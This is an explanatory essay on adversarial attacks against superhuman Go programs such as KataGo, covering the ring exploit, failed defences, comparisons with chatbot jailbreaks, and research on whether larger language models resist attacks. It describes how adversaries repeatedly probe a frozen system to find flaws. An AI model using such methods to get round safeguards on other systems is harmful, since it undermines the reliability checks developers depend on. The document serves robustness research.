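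Improving average performance can also leave a serious flaw in place. Large, endangered rings are so rare in ordinary play that losing every game containing one would lower a program's overall win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is under one Elo point. Nobody would notice this in its rating, but an adversary can produce a ring in nearly every game. Any system that developers train and test mainly on typical cases could have similar flaws.

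In *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a 2024 Scientific American article, the computer scientist Stephen Casper called the failed defences some of the strongest evidence yet that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably as intended. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, compared the exploits to jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to give out harmful information it was trained to withhold. He saw little prospect of fixing jailbreaks soon if researchers couldn't solve the problem in Go.

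How widely the argument applies depends on whether KataGo was a hard target. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so success would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable. But they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their success is evidence for either explanation, that exploits are common in strong systems or that Go is an easier target than they thought.

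Some features of Go support the second explanation. A ring can stay in danger for dozens of moves before anything happens, and losing one huge group can decide the game. The lack of a comparable exploit against top chess engines also supports it, but only weakly, because few people have seriously tried to find one.

### Why a general system might be different

KataGo has no memory of its last game. A commenter in *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that a person who loses to a trick usually remembers it or hears about it from others. Another commenter expects that a person fooled once or twice would realise they had misunderstood something and work out what, whereas KataGo repeats the mistake.

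A third commenter, an amateur of about 3 dan, suggests that Go players rely on something like theorems. In a simple race to capture, if your group has 21 liberties and your opponent's has 20, you know you will win. Checking this by search would require looking about 40 moves ahead. A program that combines intuition with search may have learned an approximation that fails in unusual cases. A system that could state the rule and check whether it applies to a ring might be immune to the attack.

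This is a good reason not to treat KataGo as typical of every powerful system. But a system that reasons well is still frozen to an attacker if it starts every game in the same state, with no memory of earlier games. Even its way of adapting during a game is then fixed, so an adversary can play it repeatedly and learn what it detects, how long that takes and what it does next. That would probably be harder than attacking KataGo, but the system wouldn't learn from its losses. To get the advantage that people have, it would need to remember earlier attacks and share that memory with its copies.

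Extra time to think doesn't always help a program resist an exploit. Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program gets more computing per move. They compare this with how quickly its win rate rises against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Against the strongest adversaries, extra search helped every hardened program less than it did against the copy. It helped much more against the gift-adversary and the atari-adversary. These results show that the value of more thinking depends on the flaw being exploited, though search isn't the same as general reasoning.

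The discovery also required large resources, and running the victim would take more of them with larger systems, especially those that spend hours on a task. A weaker party without such resources might never find an exploit that exists. But someone only has to find it once, and Dota 2 players found one without training a machine.

### Could the same method work on people?

Several LessWrong commenters think people only appear harder to exploit because nobody can study them in this way. One imagines a program that plays the same Go professional millions of times, travelling back in time after each game. It might find a mistaken belief that the professional has never noticed. A sceptical commenter concedes that this might work if the professional forgot every game, even though professionals vary their moves. But the commenter doubts that another person could easily learn to use what the program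 found.

Nobody has run a million-game search against a person whose memory resets, so the evidence shows only that people lack the particular flaw these exploits target. They might not resist an equally thorough attack. Some cite con artists and stage magicians as evidence that people also make predictable mistakes. Sceptics reply that no magician can win at Go by playing moves that confuse the opponent's senses, which is a fair distinction because a magician controls far more of what the audience sees than a Go player can.

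A stronger opponent can also study its challenger. The cyclic-adversary lost even to a novice, and KataGo soon learned to beat each adversary it trained against. A challenger who relies on one plan is therefore vulnerable if the opponent learns of it first.

The attacker has the advantage while the stronger party is fixed and the plan is secret. That advantage shrinks if the stronger party can respond between games, because a known flaw usually takes little work to repair. Human challengers are harder to copy than programs, but they leave records of their play. Before a world championship match, chess players use computers to look for lines that may not be objectively best but lead a particular opponent into difficult positions.

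### Whether larger models resist attacks better

Evidence from language models gives some support to both sides. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked models whose sizes spanned roughly a thousandfold range. Larger models weren't consistently harder to attack unless the researchers also trained them to resist. With that training, larger models learned more from each example, and their defences often transferred better to new kinds of attack.

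Attackers still had the advantage at the model sizes tested. Doubling the computing used for adversarial training didn't force attackers to double theirs. But adversarial training became more effective as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage. The models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and the attacks used text instead of game moves, so the experiments don't show whether a general system would be vulnerable to anything like the ring attack.

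The Go results fit part of this picture, since ordinary training didn't remove the flaw, while training on attacks made new ones more expensive.

### Is an exploitable program superhuman?

In ordinary play, FineArt is clearly stronger than human professionals. According to Lantz, it wins around 90% of casual online games against them even after giving them a two-stone handicap. Those games allow only a minute per move, but no human could expect such results.

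A strong amateur can use the ring attack to win most games, which makes it harder to call Go programs "superhuman" without qualification. Gleave told Scientific American that he had wrestled with the question and that his team now says "typically superhuman". Wu calls the best Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Tseng and colleagues' standard of human robustness requires a system's worst performance to be better than a person's average performance. That person can be a layperson, an expert or a world champion. KataGo fails the standard even when the person is an ordinary amateur.

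The standard has to specify which opponents count. Tseng and colleagues imagine an all-powerful opponent that always beats the program but resigns as soon as a person takes over. No program could pass a test that included it. Excluding such artificial cases doesn't help KataGo, because researchers have trained the opponents that beat it, and people can imitate them.

Human robustness requires a program to avoid mistakes that a person wouldn't make, but not to play perfectly. It therefore doesn't hold programs to a higher standard than people, even though a human champion might also lose to an adversary trained on a frozen copy of that champion. Nobody has tested this.

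The meaning of Wu's phrase "on average" also depends on who the opponents are. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 10% against people who know an exploit. If 1% of its opponents know the exploit, it wins about 98% of its games. If half of them know it, the same program wins about 55%.

Huan Zhang, a computer scientist who commented on the failed defences, warned against concluding that people will keep important advantages over AI for long. He thought the main lesson was that researchers don't fully understand the systems they build. A program can be far better than any person at most of a game and still lack something a beginner understands, and its rating won't show what is missing.
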